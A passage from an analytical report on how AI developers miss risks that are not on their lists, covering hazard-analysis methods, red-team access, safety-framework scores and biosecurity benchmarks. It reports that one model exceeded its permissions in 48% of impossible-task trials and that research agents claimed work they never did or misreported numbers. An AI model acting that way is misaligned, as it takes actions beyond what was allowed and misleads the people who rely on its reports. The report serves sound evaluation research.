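These cases support Gaikwad's main point that a valid test can provide no information about whatever it leaves out, but they resemble missing AI domains to different degrees. The cryptographers seem not to have noticed what they were leaving out. The FDA knew whom it was excluding and had a reason, so its policy is more like OpenAI's decision to take nuclear weapons off its tracked list. In the oximeter case, researchers had found the gap and published it fifteen years before it got wide attention.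 Bringing in outsiders helps most when an organisation hasn't noticed a gap. When the exclusion is deliberate or a warning has been ignored, somebody needs the authority to make the organisation respond, and Gaikwad argues that both fields improved through new funding, venues and mandates.

### What would count against the argument

Gaikwad names three results that would undermine this view. The first would be an automated attacker finding harms specific to non-Western settings as often as people from those settings do, while confined to an English-centred list. Gaikwad cites no study that makes this comparison directly. The closest is a study of MM-ART, an automated method that found up to 195% more safety failures in long conversations in other languages than in single questions in English. But that comparison changed both the language and the length of the conversation. The study also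 shows that automation works well once someone has set it to test languages other than English, which is compatible with Gaikwad's view.

The second result would be that the harms English benchmarks miss are scattered at random across languages and countries. In a small experiment by Gaikwad, one model gave unsafe answers more often in five other languages than in English, which suggests the missed harms are not scattered at random. However, the experiment used translations of harms already on an English list. The third result would be that incident reports capture harms equally well in every language, but the available evidence, discussed below, is against that.

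None of the argument's three tests has refuted it so far, but all of them concern languages and places, so none would show whether developers have overlooked a field of knowledge. The first step of the argument applies well to fields of knowledge, since people who build biological tests naturally think of human disease before crop disease. The evidence applies less well, because a model that is less safe in Swahili may still be harmless in every science that developers haven't listed.

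The claim about automation may also become outdated quickly. A program confined to a list of categories cannot, almost by definition, find one that is missing. But OpenAI's 2024 research already used a language model to brainstorm an attacker's goals within a topic that people had chosen, and today's models are far more capable. Gaikwad says that spotting a missing category usually takes familiarity with the setting where the harm occurs. Current models were trained on a great deal of text about most settings, but it would take an experiment to find out whether they could spot a missing category, and the paper does not include one.

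### Can incident reports fill the gap?

Gaikwad says the strongest counterargument is that developers don't need to foresee every harm, because they can release a model, collect reports of what goes wrong and add each new kind of problem to their tests. Gaikwad accepts that this approach has helped and probably accounts for some of the recent improvement in models' safety outside English.

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in in July shows how quickly a new test can follow an incident. By September, OpenAI had a test, based on the break-in, of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would exceed its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. An accident prompted this test, so no outside expert had to predict the problem.

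Gaikwad objects that nobody can learn from an incident until somebody reports it. Public incident databases draw mostly on English-language news, so they underrepresent harms to people in remote places or marginalised groups. Developers then decide which reports to act on. Faster updates mostly help people whose problems already reach the developer.

Some victims may not know they have anything to report. The AI adviser in Kenya that recommended questionable insecticide practices also raised yields, so farmers who used it had good reason to be pleased. It took a specialist to recognise the problem. An incident system that depends on complaints will probably miss such harms in any language.

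The historical parallels don't fully support either side of this dispute. Anderson discovered the problem in cryptography by studying frauds that had already happened, so incident reports did reveal the gap, and an outsider's perspective was useful mainly for interpreting them. But banks could absorb the losses while they learned. OpenAI's criteria for a Tracked Category focus on harms that are immediate or impossible to remedy, and the first incident involving such a harm would be the catastrophe itself. Reports of near misses are more useful for these harms, which is a good reason for the EU's code to make signatories consider them. However, if a severe harm nearly occurred in an unlisted field, someone would still have to recognise the event as a near miss.

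### Whom developers invite, and on what terms

The most serious limit on expert red teaming, which OpenAI identified in 2023, is that if a developer recruits from the domains on its list, most of the findings will be about those domains. Testers with open-ended instructions can look outside them, and some researchers want to make such testing a duty, but a virologist's training will still shape what they look for. Inviting people from every field would be expensive, and Ahmad and colleagues say the method already takes too much time and money for many smaller organisations.

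Some experts also lack security clearance. OpenAI recruited specialists in nuclear risk for GPT-4, but by 2025 it was arguing that nobody could fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Experts without clearance may not recognise that an answer is dangerous, and secrecy rules may stop cleared experts from explaining why it is.

Outside experts often have little time to test a model. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, gave OpenAI preliminary findings on 30 October, and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. That was enough time for OpenAI to correct a safeguard, but it would hardly have been enough to write a threat model and build a test for an unfamiliar field. Earlier that year, SecureBio had access to another model from 2 to 9 April.

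Experts may also find it harder to judge what they see. Ahmad and colleagues warned in 2024 that testers would need more knowledge as models improved. By the summer of 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than any human expert on each of SecureBio's four knowledge benchmarks, although SecureBio's scientists still found its judgement limited. A tester who discovers a new danger also creates an information hazard, so a developer that adds testers has to trust more people with what they find.

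Outside testers' access is improving, but mainly for other kinds of risk. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research complained in September that outsiders had often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before release. In November OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations that will work inside the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI and can explain publicly what limited their work. NPR reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the arrangements appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

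OpenAI's embedded assessment pilots cover alignment, safeguards and monitoring, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One of them includes something close to a search for gaps in testing. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will spend six weeks reviewing the scope and quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and will report their views to the company and the public. No developer appears to have announced a similar outside review of the physical domains it tests.

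## Proposals for finding risks that nobody has listed

Outside experts who test a model usually work in fields that its developer has chosen, so they find harms in other fields only by chance. Aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries have routine procedures for finding hazards before they cause accidents, and some researchers want AI developers to adopt these procedures.

### A duty to look

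One of the fullest proposals comes mainly from SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a developer start with the risks that researchers have already described, using published catalogues such as the AI Risk Repository. The developer could leave out a risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and would have to record the reason. This reverses the burden of proof in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, where a risk has to meet five criteria before the company tracks it.

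Scientists rarely agree about the risks of advanced AI, so a developer that followed this rule literally would have to keep most of the risks in the catalogue. It wouldn't have to build a test for each one, and could still concentrate its detailed work on the most severe and probable harms.

Campos and colleagues propose open-ended red teaming to find risks that no catalogue contains. Testers can look beyond the risk categories the developer set in advance. Both the developer's staff and outsiders would do this, and they would need relevant expertise, enough time and access, and a systematic way of exploring the model. The developer would also promise not to interfere with or suppress the outsiders' findings.

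Campos and colleagues' example of a discovery is a model's ability to read very long documents. A user can give the model specialist material that was not in its training data, so evaluators would need to revise a risk assessment that considered only what the model had learned in training. The example concerns biology, so it is a new route to a harm already on the list. The researchers say their main aim is to find "risk factors" that earlier analysis missed, which is a more modest goal than finding a whole new domain.

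If the testers find something that looks severe, the developer examines it in stages, starting with quick checks and doing more thorough work only if the problem seems real. The developer then writes a step-by-step account of how the harm could happen. Nuclear engineers do this with event trees, which work forward from an initial event to its possible consequences, and fault trees, which work backward from a failure to its possible causes. This account is the threat model, and once it is written the developer can start building tests.

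Developers can do most of this work before the final training run, which reduces the risk of delaying a release. But open-ended red teaming needs a working model, so much of the search for unlisted risks would happen when developers have the least time.

### What twelve companies have promised

In December 2025 SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a review that measured twelve developers' safety frameworks against this proposal. The review scored each framework on 65 criteria, giving 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% for each. A score of 0% means the framework doesn't mention the subject, 10% means it barely acknowledges the subject, and 50% means it covers the subject moderately well. Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

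None of the twelve frameworks scored above 10% on having a process for identifying new risk domains, and nine scored 0%. Amazon and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, indicated that red teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA said it might test for "emerging risks". Stelling and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 2023 framework included a workstream to search for unknown unknowns, which OpenAI later removed from the policy.

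Scores were low, with a median of 18% overall and a maximum of 34%, for Anthropic. The reviewers calculated that a company could reach 54% by copying the best existing commitment on each criterion. That company would still score no more than 10% on finding new domains.

The companies also said little about the risks they had left out. Most covered two to four domains from cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, manipulation and loss of control. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining their exclusions. OpenAI and Meta published criteria for including a risk but did not show how the excluded risks failed to meet them.

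Cohere, a Canadian developer, excluded nuclear and radiological risks and the risk of models copying themselves because, it said, studies of these risks had limited "methodological maturity" and often lacked clear threat models. This would not justify excluding them under the rule proposed by Campos and colleagues, because a shortage of good studies is different from agreement that a risk is negligible. A company that follows Cohere's reasoning will tend to exclude the risks that researchers have studied least.

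These scores measure written commitments, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They read only the frameworks, so a company would keep its score even if it ignored its promises, and would score 0% if it searched carefully without promising to. For example, Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 research paper, but the reviewers couldn't tell whether the practice had continued and gave no credit for it. They also didn't count OpenAI's exploratory testing of GPT-4o, because the company reported it in a system card.

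SaferAI also has a stake in the result. It wrote the standard, several people worked on both papers, and, as the reviewers disclose, it helped G42 write its framework. This matters most for scores in the middle of the scale, which depend on how generously a reviewer reads vague sentences. The zeros are less affected because anyone can check whether a document mentions a process for finding new risks.

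Some of the documents have changed since the assessment closed. Anthropic issued a third version of its policy in February 2026. Stelling and colleagues note that it drops a commitment to pause unilaterally and that Anthropic explained the change at length, but they did not rescore the policy. OpenAI's legal framework of May 2026 might earn a few points for mentioning structured processes for identifying risks. The EU's code now obliges signatories to look for risks beyond the required four, so more companies will probably describe such a search in writing.

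By contrast, Google DeepMind removed detail in an earlier revision. It had specified that its monitoring after release would draw on sources including incidents of misuse and updated threat models, but in the next version it committed only to "post-market monitoring". Nobody appears to have rescored the 2026 documents, so the zeros apply to the industry in 2025.

### Hazard workshops

A company that wanted to search more systematically could start with a workshop. The usual inputs are a description of the system, a facilitator, and a team whose members know different parts of it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a review led from the University of Oxford, describe several versions:

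- Hazard identification (HAZID) is a structured brainstorm early in a project. The team names hazards, the events that could set them off, the consequences, and any existing protections.
- A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) examines a design in detail. The team combines each feature, such as the flow through a pipe, with guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less", and asks what could cause each deviation and what would follow.
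- The structured what-if technique (SWIFT) is quicker. A facilitator uses prompts such as "timing" or "amount" to ask a series of "what if" questions.

The team commonly records the risks in a risk register, along with the assumptions and methods behind them. Prompts like these make people consider questions that wouldn't otherwise occur to them, which is what the drug designers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals needed.

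There is little good evidence on how much these workshops find, but an experiment by Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), reported in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, gives some idea. They studied a London clinic service that monitors patients taking the blood thinner warfarin. Two groups of five people, matched by profession, examined the same diagram of the clinic's work on the same day. One group spent two hours using SWIFT, and the other spent six hours using a version of failure modes and effects analysis, in which the team asks how each step could fail and rates how likely and how serious the failure would be.

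The SWIFT group listed 61 risks and the other group listed 72. Fewer than half of the risks on either list appeared on the other, even counting partial matches. The researchers used this overlap to estimate how many risks there were altogether, with a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose someone catches 61 fish in a lake, tags them and puts them back. If about a third of the next catch have tags, then the 61 tagged fish are probably about a third of all the fish in the lake. The formula is

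N ≈ (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two lists and m is the number of risks they share. If each partial match counts as half, m is about 23 and the estimate is roughly 190. The two groups together had found about 110 different risks, so they would have missed around 80. The true number may well be higher, because the formula assumes that every risk is equally easy to find. In practice both groups will notice the obvious ones, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

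Both groups also missed problems that the clinic already knew about. Earlier investigations had found that some of the most serious risks arose when patients moved between the clinic and other health services. The diagram covered only work under the clinic's direct control, and both lists largely omitted these risks. One group did discuss whether patients understood their treatment, but set the subject aside because it didn't fit the procedure. Potts and colleagues recommend recording such issues and regularly reconsidering the scope.

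The clinic's experience supports using workshops alongside other methods, since the workshops identified many risks that earlier interviews and incident reviews had missed. It doesn't show that the workshops' structure was the reason, because the experiment had no comparison group that simply talked for six hours, and such a group might also have found new risks.

A clinic is also much easier to analyse than a general-purpose AI model. Its staff can diagram every step of their work, whereas a model's users may ask it to do almost anything. Ziosi and colleagues warn that this variety makes it harder to apply methods that engineers developed for systems with clear limits and predictable behaviour. They cite a recent adaptation of these methods in which analysts go through a model's capabilities, its knowledge of different domains, and what its surroundings allow it to do. Including domain knowledge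 makes analysts consider fields of knowledge explicitly, but they still have to decide which fields to include.

### Cause-and-effect diagrams

A cause-and-effect diagram, also called a fishbone diagram after its shape, starts with a harm and works back to its causes. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, explain the method with a burst aircraft tyre. The team writes the failure at the fish's head and draws a bone for each broad type of cause, such as equipment, people, environment and methods. For each bone, the team keeps asking "why?" or "how might that occur?" until the answers stop being useful. It might trace the burst to a mismatched pair of tyres, and the mismatch to a mechanic who replaced an old tyre with a newer version. The team then discusses which causes are most important.

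The method needs few resources and little training. Koessler and Schuett think the categories make a team less likely to miss a cause than plain brainstorming would, which is plausible, but they don't cite a comparison. They also point out that if a team leaves out a category, it will miss every cause in it, and that the diagram can't represent feedback loops, such as competition that leads each company to cut corners because the others do. Sometimes the finished diagram contains only causes the team already knew.

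The method is better for explaining a new risk than for finding one, because somebody has to name the harm before the team can begin. Campos and colleagues propose using it in roughly this way, as an early check on something the red team has found.

### Systems-theoretic process analysis

Engineers developed systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for accidents that can happen even when every part works as intended, because the parts interact badly. They have used it widely in aviation, rail and other hazardous industries. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes four stages, which are easiest to follow with a harmless example, such as an outdoor swimming pool.

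1. The analysts decide what the system includes and which losses they want to prevent, such as the death of a swimmer. They then list hazards, meaning conditions that could lead to a loss in bad circumstances. People being in the water during a thunderstorm is one. Turning a hazard around gives a safety rule, in this case that nobody may be in the water during a thunderstorm.
2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls what. The manager instructs the lifeguard, the lifeguard can order swimmers out, and information about the weather and the swimmers comes back the other way.
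3. They take each instruction and ask how it could be unsafe. The lifeguard might not clear the pool when a storm comes, might clear it in a way that causes a crush at the steps, might do it too late, or might let people back in too soon.
4. They work out why each of these could happen. Perhaps the storm warning reached the office, and everyone there assumed that the lifeguard had received it too.

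The analysts end up with a list of unsafe actions and the circumstances behind each one, and they can trace each action to particular losses. In the last step of the pool example, no equipment has broken and everyone has followed their instructions, so a search for faulty parts would probably have found nothing.

Google tried the method on the reliability of its own services, and two engineers working part-time for five months found defects. According to Google's account, quoted by Mylius, an analysis done at the outset "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This is encouraging, though the important defects are easier to recognise after the incidents have happened. Mylius also applied STPA to a published AI scenario and concluded that it can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss. This conclusion is tentative because no second team analysed the same scenario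 without the method.

Mylius argues that without a systematic method, no one can be highly confident that they haven't missed a significant risk. That seems right, but using a systematic method isn't enough to justify such confidence. The clinic's two groups both followed systematic methods, and each missed many risks that the other found.

Like a fishbone diagram, STPA begins with the outcomes people want to avoid. If analysts define a loss broadly, as many deaths, for example, they may discover an unexpected route to it, but the analysis won't include damage to farming unless someone lists it as a loss. STPA is also better suited to finding failures of control, such as a monitor that raises an alarm too late, than to identifying which areas of a model's scientific knowledge could be dangerous.

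### Horizon scanning and expert elicitation

Horizon scanning is a search for early signs of developments that might become important. Participants collect candidates from research papers, news and their own fields, then narrow the list. Horizon scanning doesn't need to start from a specific harm, so it is a more promising way to find an unlisted domain than methods that do.

The narrowing often relies on expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists for their judgement. In a common form, the Delphi technique, the organisers choose a panel and write a questionnaire, which the experts answer separately. The organisers then return a summary of the answers, and the experts can revise their own over one or more further rounds. This produces a set of estimates or rankings and shows how far the panel agrees. Experts can take part remotely and anonymously, so a junior specialist can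 disagree with a famous one without embarrassment.

Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend Delphi to AI companies but only encourage them to use STPA. But they classify Delphi as a way to judge how likely a risk is, so someone still has to identify the possible risks first.

At least one horizon scan has given an early warning. Its participants collected 70 issues and reduced them to 20, and the resulting review of biological engineering mentioned the possible misuse of Insect Allies a year before the public dispute. But one success doesn't show how often horizon scans work. Judging the method properly would also require a count of its false alarms and the dangers it missed.

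A panel can also vote out the most important risk. A panel that ranked dangers by average score in 2022 might well have dropped mirror life in the first round. A questionnaire doesn't easily reproduce the conversations that later changed specialists' minds about it.

In scenario analysis, a group picks a few forces that could shape the future, combines them into several possible futures, and considers what could go wrong in each. Two forces that could each go either way produce four scenarios. Koessler and Schuett note that little evidence shows that scenarios developed this way come true, so the technique is better for prompting ideas than for predicting.

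### What developers and researchers have tried

The *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence led by Yoshua Bengio with guidance from more than 100 experts, includes tables of methods and examples of their use on general-purpose AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that the two prominent methods for identifying risks are threat modelling and taxonomies, which sort risks into categories. Meta and Anthropic both report using threat modelling. The methods discussed above have a thinner record:

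| Method | Starting point | Reported use on advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended red teaming | A working model | OpenAI and Anthropic have described examples |
| Hazard workshops | A description of the system | Developers mention expert workshops but describe no systematic method |
| Cause-and-effect diagrams | A known harm | Researchers have proposed them for analysing AI incidents |
| STPA | Losses to prevent | Researchers have applied it in published studies |
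| Delphi | A panel and a set of questions | Researchers have used it to explore possible futures |
| Scenario analysis | Forces that could shape the future | Researchers and the UK government have used it |

The table draws on published work, so it may omit private work. As far as the public record shows, developers rely mostly on methods that organise harms somebody has already described. A good taxonomy can reveal an empty category, which is how chemists once predicted missing elements. But according to Ziosi and colleagues, Koessler and Schuett caution that a taxonomy can also look complete when it isn't.

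The two reviews differ on why companies do so little to find new risks. Stelling and colleagues say that methods for open-ended red teaming exist but companies have generally not written them into their frameworks, which makes the problem largely one of adoption. Ziosi and colleagues list unknown risks and unprecedented events among the problems for which established methods are inadequate. They call on developers, complexity researchers and outside evaluators to work on these problems, and they maintain an online list of open problems.

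Nobody has shown that any of the proposed methods reliably finds a new domain of AI risk, so a company can't promise that a search will succeed. It can still promise to search, to name the people responsible and to report how they searched, as OpenAI partly did in 2023.

### Long lists and how to shorten them

A successful search can produce a list too long for anyone to act on. Bengio and colleagues describe prioritizing among diverse risks as a key challenge for policymakers. In hospitals, where these methods have a longer record, a few items sometimes account for most of the risk. *Prospective methods for identifying perioperative risk‐assessment methods for patient safety*, a review of ways to make surgery safer, describes a SWIFT study that found 102 risks. Participants in the study judged that the top 20 recommendations covered about 75% of the total estimated risk.

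That estimate came from people who knew the work well and had seen many of the failures. An analyst who identifies an unprecedented AI risk has no such experience. Ranking new risks by severity alone doesn't help much either, because almost any harm can look catastrophic if someone imagines a bad enough version of it. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies published scores for the probability or severity of the harms they had modelled.

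Rankings can also vary between groups. At the London clinic, the team that rated its risks put 12 of them in the most serious class and marked them for further analysis. None of the 12 fully matched anything on the other team's list, and seven had no match at all.

The staged approach that Campos and colleagues propose is sensible. If the first check takes a specialist an afternoon, a developer can check many weak leads and reserve large studies for the few that pass. The approach would still need a rule for dropping leads. Their rule for known risks requires scientific agreement and would be hard to apply to a risk that only a handful of people have considered.

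### The people in the room

All these methods depend on what the participants know. Bengio and colleagues report that a red team's membership and instructions can significantly change what it finds, and that researchers have questioned whether red teaming gives reproducible results. They add that a team's failure to find a risk doesn't mean the risk is low, especially if the team had limited time or access.

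A facilitator can make sure that everyone in a workshop speaks, and an anonymous questionnaire makes it easier to give unpopular opinions. Neither can supply knowledge that none of the participants have, so a workshop of virologists and security engineers will probably produce little about crops, however good the prompts are.

This is also a reason to use several methods with different people, as Koessler and Schuett advise, and as Potts and colleagues do too. The human effort required may be falling. Mylius suggested in September 2025 that language models could do more of the analysis if it followed a systematic procedure, and models have improved a great deal since then. They could probably take over much of the routine work in STPA, such as applying the same four questions to hundreds of instructions. It is harder to predict whether they would also identify a loss that the human analysts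 had left out.

### Records that could help an attacker

Campos and colleagues want developers to document their scenarios, methods and experts, and to share the record with relevant stakeholders. Sharing accident scenarios is mostly beneficial, but a record of deliberate misuse scenarios could be an information hazard, because an attacker who read it would learn which harms specialists consider most severe and where the protections are weak. Ziosi and colleagues similarly warn that realistic evaluations in areas relevant to national security may themselves pose security risks.

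Developers can limit the danger by giving regulators a full version and the public at most a summary, as under the EU's code. But then outside specialists, who might notice what is missing, can't see the full list. A company could reduce this problem by publishing how it searched, which fields its experts came from and how it decided what to exclude, while keeping the dangerous scenarios private. That would have been enough to improve its score in SaferAI's review, where frameworks could earn credit for committing to a search without naming anything it had found.

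## Can tests of general scientific ability stand in for separate domains?

A search for unlisted risks can turn up more candidates than a developer could build tests for. One alternative is to measure abilities used across many sciences, such as interpreting messy results or inventing a new method. If a model suddenly became much better at these, its developer would have reason to worry about many fields at once, including ones nobody had listed. OpenAI tried two small tests of this kind on GPT-6.2, though both came from biology, a field the company already tracks.

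### Two exploratory tests

In EUREKA-Bench, a model has to develop a new method for a prediction problem in computational biology and write the code for it. The problems cover five topics, including enzyme function, protein stability and gene regulation, according to the system card passages that Turner quotes. OpenAI checks the method's predictions against results it has held back, and separately grades how novel the method is. It needs both grades because a model can predict well by copying a standard method, and a highly original method can still give wrong predictions. OpenAI uses the test as a stand-in for scientific creativity, which could lead to threats that are hard to anticipate.

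Bio-Probe tests whether a model can predict how real experiments turned out. Seven academics gave OpenAI 21 results from 2025 or 2026 that they had not yet shared publicly, so a model can't have memorised them. In each trial the model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. OpenAI wants to know whether a model could help researchers decide which hypotheses to test.

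Twenty-one results make a small sample. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model judged 15 of the 21 correctly, or 71%. The 95% interval would run from about 50% to 86%, so the model might be no better than chance. Running it many times on the same results would average out the variation in its answers but wouldn't add any experiments. If most of the hypotheses turned out to be right, a model that always predicted success would also score well without any insight.

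OpenAI calls both tests exploratory. In its table of contents, OpenAI lists the tests it uses to assess High and Critical biological capability separately from "additional informational assessments", so a good score on an exploratory test probably wouldn't change a model's rating by itself.

The system card also describes a more direct test of the ability that worries OpenAI. Two leading experts in pandemic science gave a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards short, open-ended requests, as someone without specialist knowledge might. Turner quotes their conclusion that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel scenarios. OpenAI could check EUREKA-Bench by running exercises like this on several models and seeing whether those that score higher on its harmless problems also worry the experts more.

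### Grading a new idea

Accuracy is fairly easy to grade because the results are known, but novelty has no answer key. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports a study of how scientists judge ideas from language models. The researchers invited the scientists behind 121,640 recent preprints to rate ideas that models had derived from their own papers, and 6,749 did. These scientists favoured ideas that resembled their own, and cared more about whether an idea was likely to be true than whether it was new. Expert graders might therefore undervalue the unusual ideas that a test like EUREKA-Bench is meant to find.

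Automated graders are much cheaper, but their ratings agreed only weakly with the experts'. A model that the researchers trained on the human ratings did much better, and was roughly as consistent as human peer reviewers. This result is encouraging for fields that have thousands of ratings to train on, but less so for fields with none. The research institute Ai2 has also announced a benchmark that tests how reliably models judge novelty (Wiggers, 2026, *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?*).

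### Do abilities carry over between fields?

Some general abilities clearly carry over to specialist domains. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published a week after the GPT-6.2 card, reports that general-purpose models designed proteins by reasoning and writing code. Laboratory tests found evidence that the designs bound to their intended targets, of which there were five. Protein design is specialist work, but reasoning and coding are very general abilities, so a developer that had measured only those two would have had some warning of this capability.

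But progress has been uneven across fields. In a post about earlier laboratory work with GPT-5, OpenAI wrote that AI's progress had been most visible in fields such as mathematics and theoretical physics, where people can check an idea rigorously without a physical experiment. It called biology "different" because most advances there depend on laboratory work. Progress can also be uneven within a single release. OpenAI described the GPT-6.2 models as its most capable so far for cybersecurity tasks, but Mowshowitz observed that their results on OpenAI's tests for High biological capability had fallen slightly. A general score that rose because of cybersecurity would have been a poor measure of biological capability.

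Even within biology, scores on different tests can move in opposite directions. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on SecureBio's virology benchmark, roughly three points higher than GPT-6 Astra, and it also did slightly better on a test about human pathogens. It did worse on a test of molecular biology and on another of highly specialised biological knowledge. An average of the four scores would have changed very little.

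Few comparable tests exist in other sciences. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) describes one that covers quantum computing, plasma physics, computational chemistry, materials science and scientific machine learning. Scientists at US national laboratories each contributed an unpublished idea for continuing their own research, along with the conditions a good follow-up paper would have to meet. Nine leading AI agents then wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the agent claimed work it had never done or reported numbers that contradicted its own records.

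This is a sensible way to grade research that has no known answer, but it needs a specialist in every field, which a general test was supposed to make unnecessary. The results also can't show whether ability in one field carries over to others, because every paper in every field failed, leaving no differences to compare. They date from October, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

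Evans finds that models' ideas were weakest in fields with several competing theories, where a researcher has to interpret evidence in context. The study covered biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and that description fits social science best.

### A trial in a real laboratory

The best public evidence on how written tests relate to practical results comes from a trial by Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which recruited 153 people with little or no experience of laboratory biology, most of them undergraduates. A statistician randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76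 people had only the internet.

For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instruction on five tasks that modelled how a laboratory produces a virus, using a safe stand-in. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. The researchers assessing the results didn't know which participants had used a model. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the companies whose models were tested, helped fund the study but did not control its design.

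| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Uplift ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks completed | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell-growing task completed | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (about 0.97 to 1.6) |
| Estimate for a typical task, pooling all five | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The main result is consistent with anything from models cutting the success rate by three-quarters to models more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but the work turned out to be much harder than they or the experts they consulted expected. With a success rate as low as 6.6%, a trial needs roughly 525 people in each group to have a 95% chance of detecting even a doubling.

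The trial is more informative about very large effects. Vaccaro and colleagues gave a fivefold gain as an example of a worrying one, and the whole interval lies below that. If Hong and colleagues had set a fivefold limit beforehand, they could have claimed that mid-2025 models fell short of it, at least for novices doing this kind of work. They could not have made the same claim with a twofold limit.

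The pooled estimate suggests that the models helped a little, with about an 85% probability that the effect on a typical task was positive. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main outcome. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the completion rate was higher in the model group for 21 of them. People who complete an early step are more likely to reach the next one, so the results are not independent and are weaker evidence than 21 out of 22 would otherwise be.

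Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold an instrument. The participants who used the models most were not noticeably more successful at growing cells.

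By this time, leading models were outscoring experts on written biology benchmarks, but those scores were a very poor predictor of what novices would achieve in a laboratory.

### What the models got wrong

Some people concluded from the trial that laboratory skill depends on practice that no chatbot can supply. Others thought that the models of 2025 weren't good enough. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND, a policy research organisation, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks to see which explanation fitted better. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the models often gave wrong advice, including about a step that people could do entirely on a computer.

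In that step, participants had to choose materials and a method for one of the core tasks. In the original analysis, 60 people in the model group requested materials, and 56 of them asked for the right ones. Only 12 succeeded, so a lack of hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several options and later used the wrong ones. According to their notebooks, only 29 people used a combination that could have worked. The success rate among those 29 was 41%, about twice the 21% (12 of 56) from the original analysis.

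If everyone who requested materials had received good advice and then succeeded at the same rate, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because the 29 may have been more careful to begin with. Also, 17 of them failed even after making the right choice. So both explanations seem partly correct. Hong and colleagues had also noticed that the models often got this step wrong, but their count of requests didn't show how many people it affected.

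Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and they handle badly written questions much better. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore think a new trial could find more uplift. Better advice is a good reason to run one, but it doesn't show how people would use the advice.

The reanalysis partly restores the case for written tests, because a test made from novices' own clumsy questions about this step would have revealed the problem without a laboratory. But that test would have covered only one decision in one procedure, which is far from a general measure of scientific ability.

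### From a score to a risk

*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a review of this kind of testing. Turner, who has worked in or near biodefence for about 15 years, says the review mostly covers what the evaluations measure and how far that is from an estimate of real-world risk.

Much of the gap between a model's benchmark score and what a person can do with its help depends on how that person uses it. A benchmark measures how often a model answers questions correctly, and experts usually write those questions in technical language. Hong and colleagues point out that a novice may not know what to ask, or may not recognise a wrong answer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a study that measured the effect of model access on people directly, by having them answer biology benchmark questions with or without a model. The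 size of that effect still depends on the resources available to the comparison group. For one long task, the researchers gave the participants the most important published paper, and they thought that doing so had probably left a model less room to help.

A person who gets an answer from a model still has to act on it. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* notes that laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and contradictory observations, whereas many benchmarks use charts and pictures selected for scientific papers. OpenAI built BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks with raw experimental data, to address this. These tasks are closer to laboratory work, but the agent still only interprets the data and doesn't handle any samples.

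SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its scores and warns that the scores don't describe how much help users could get from the product with its safeguards in place. Even the Active Site trial, the most realistic of these tests, supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, so it didn't test whether people could obtain them. Neither benchmarks nor trials measure how many people would attempt a harmful project or how much damage they would do. A risk estimate needs all of this information, and most of it differs from one field to another.

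### What a developer could do with a general score

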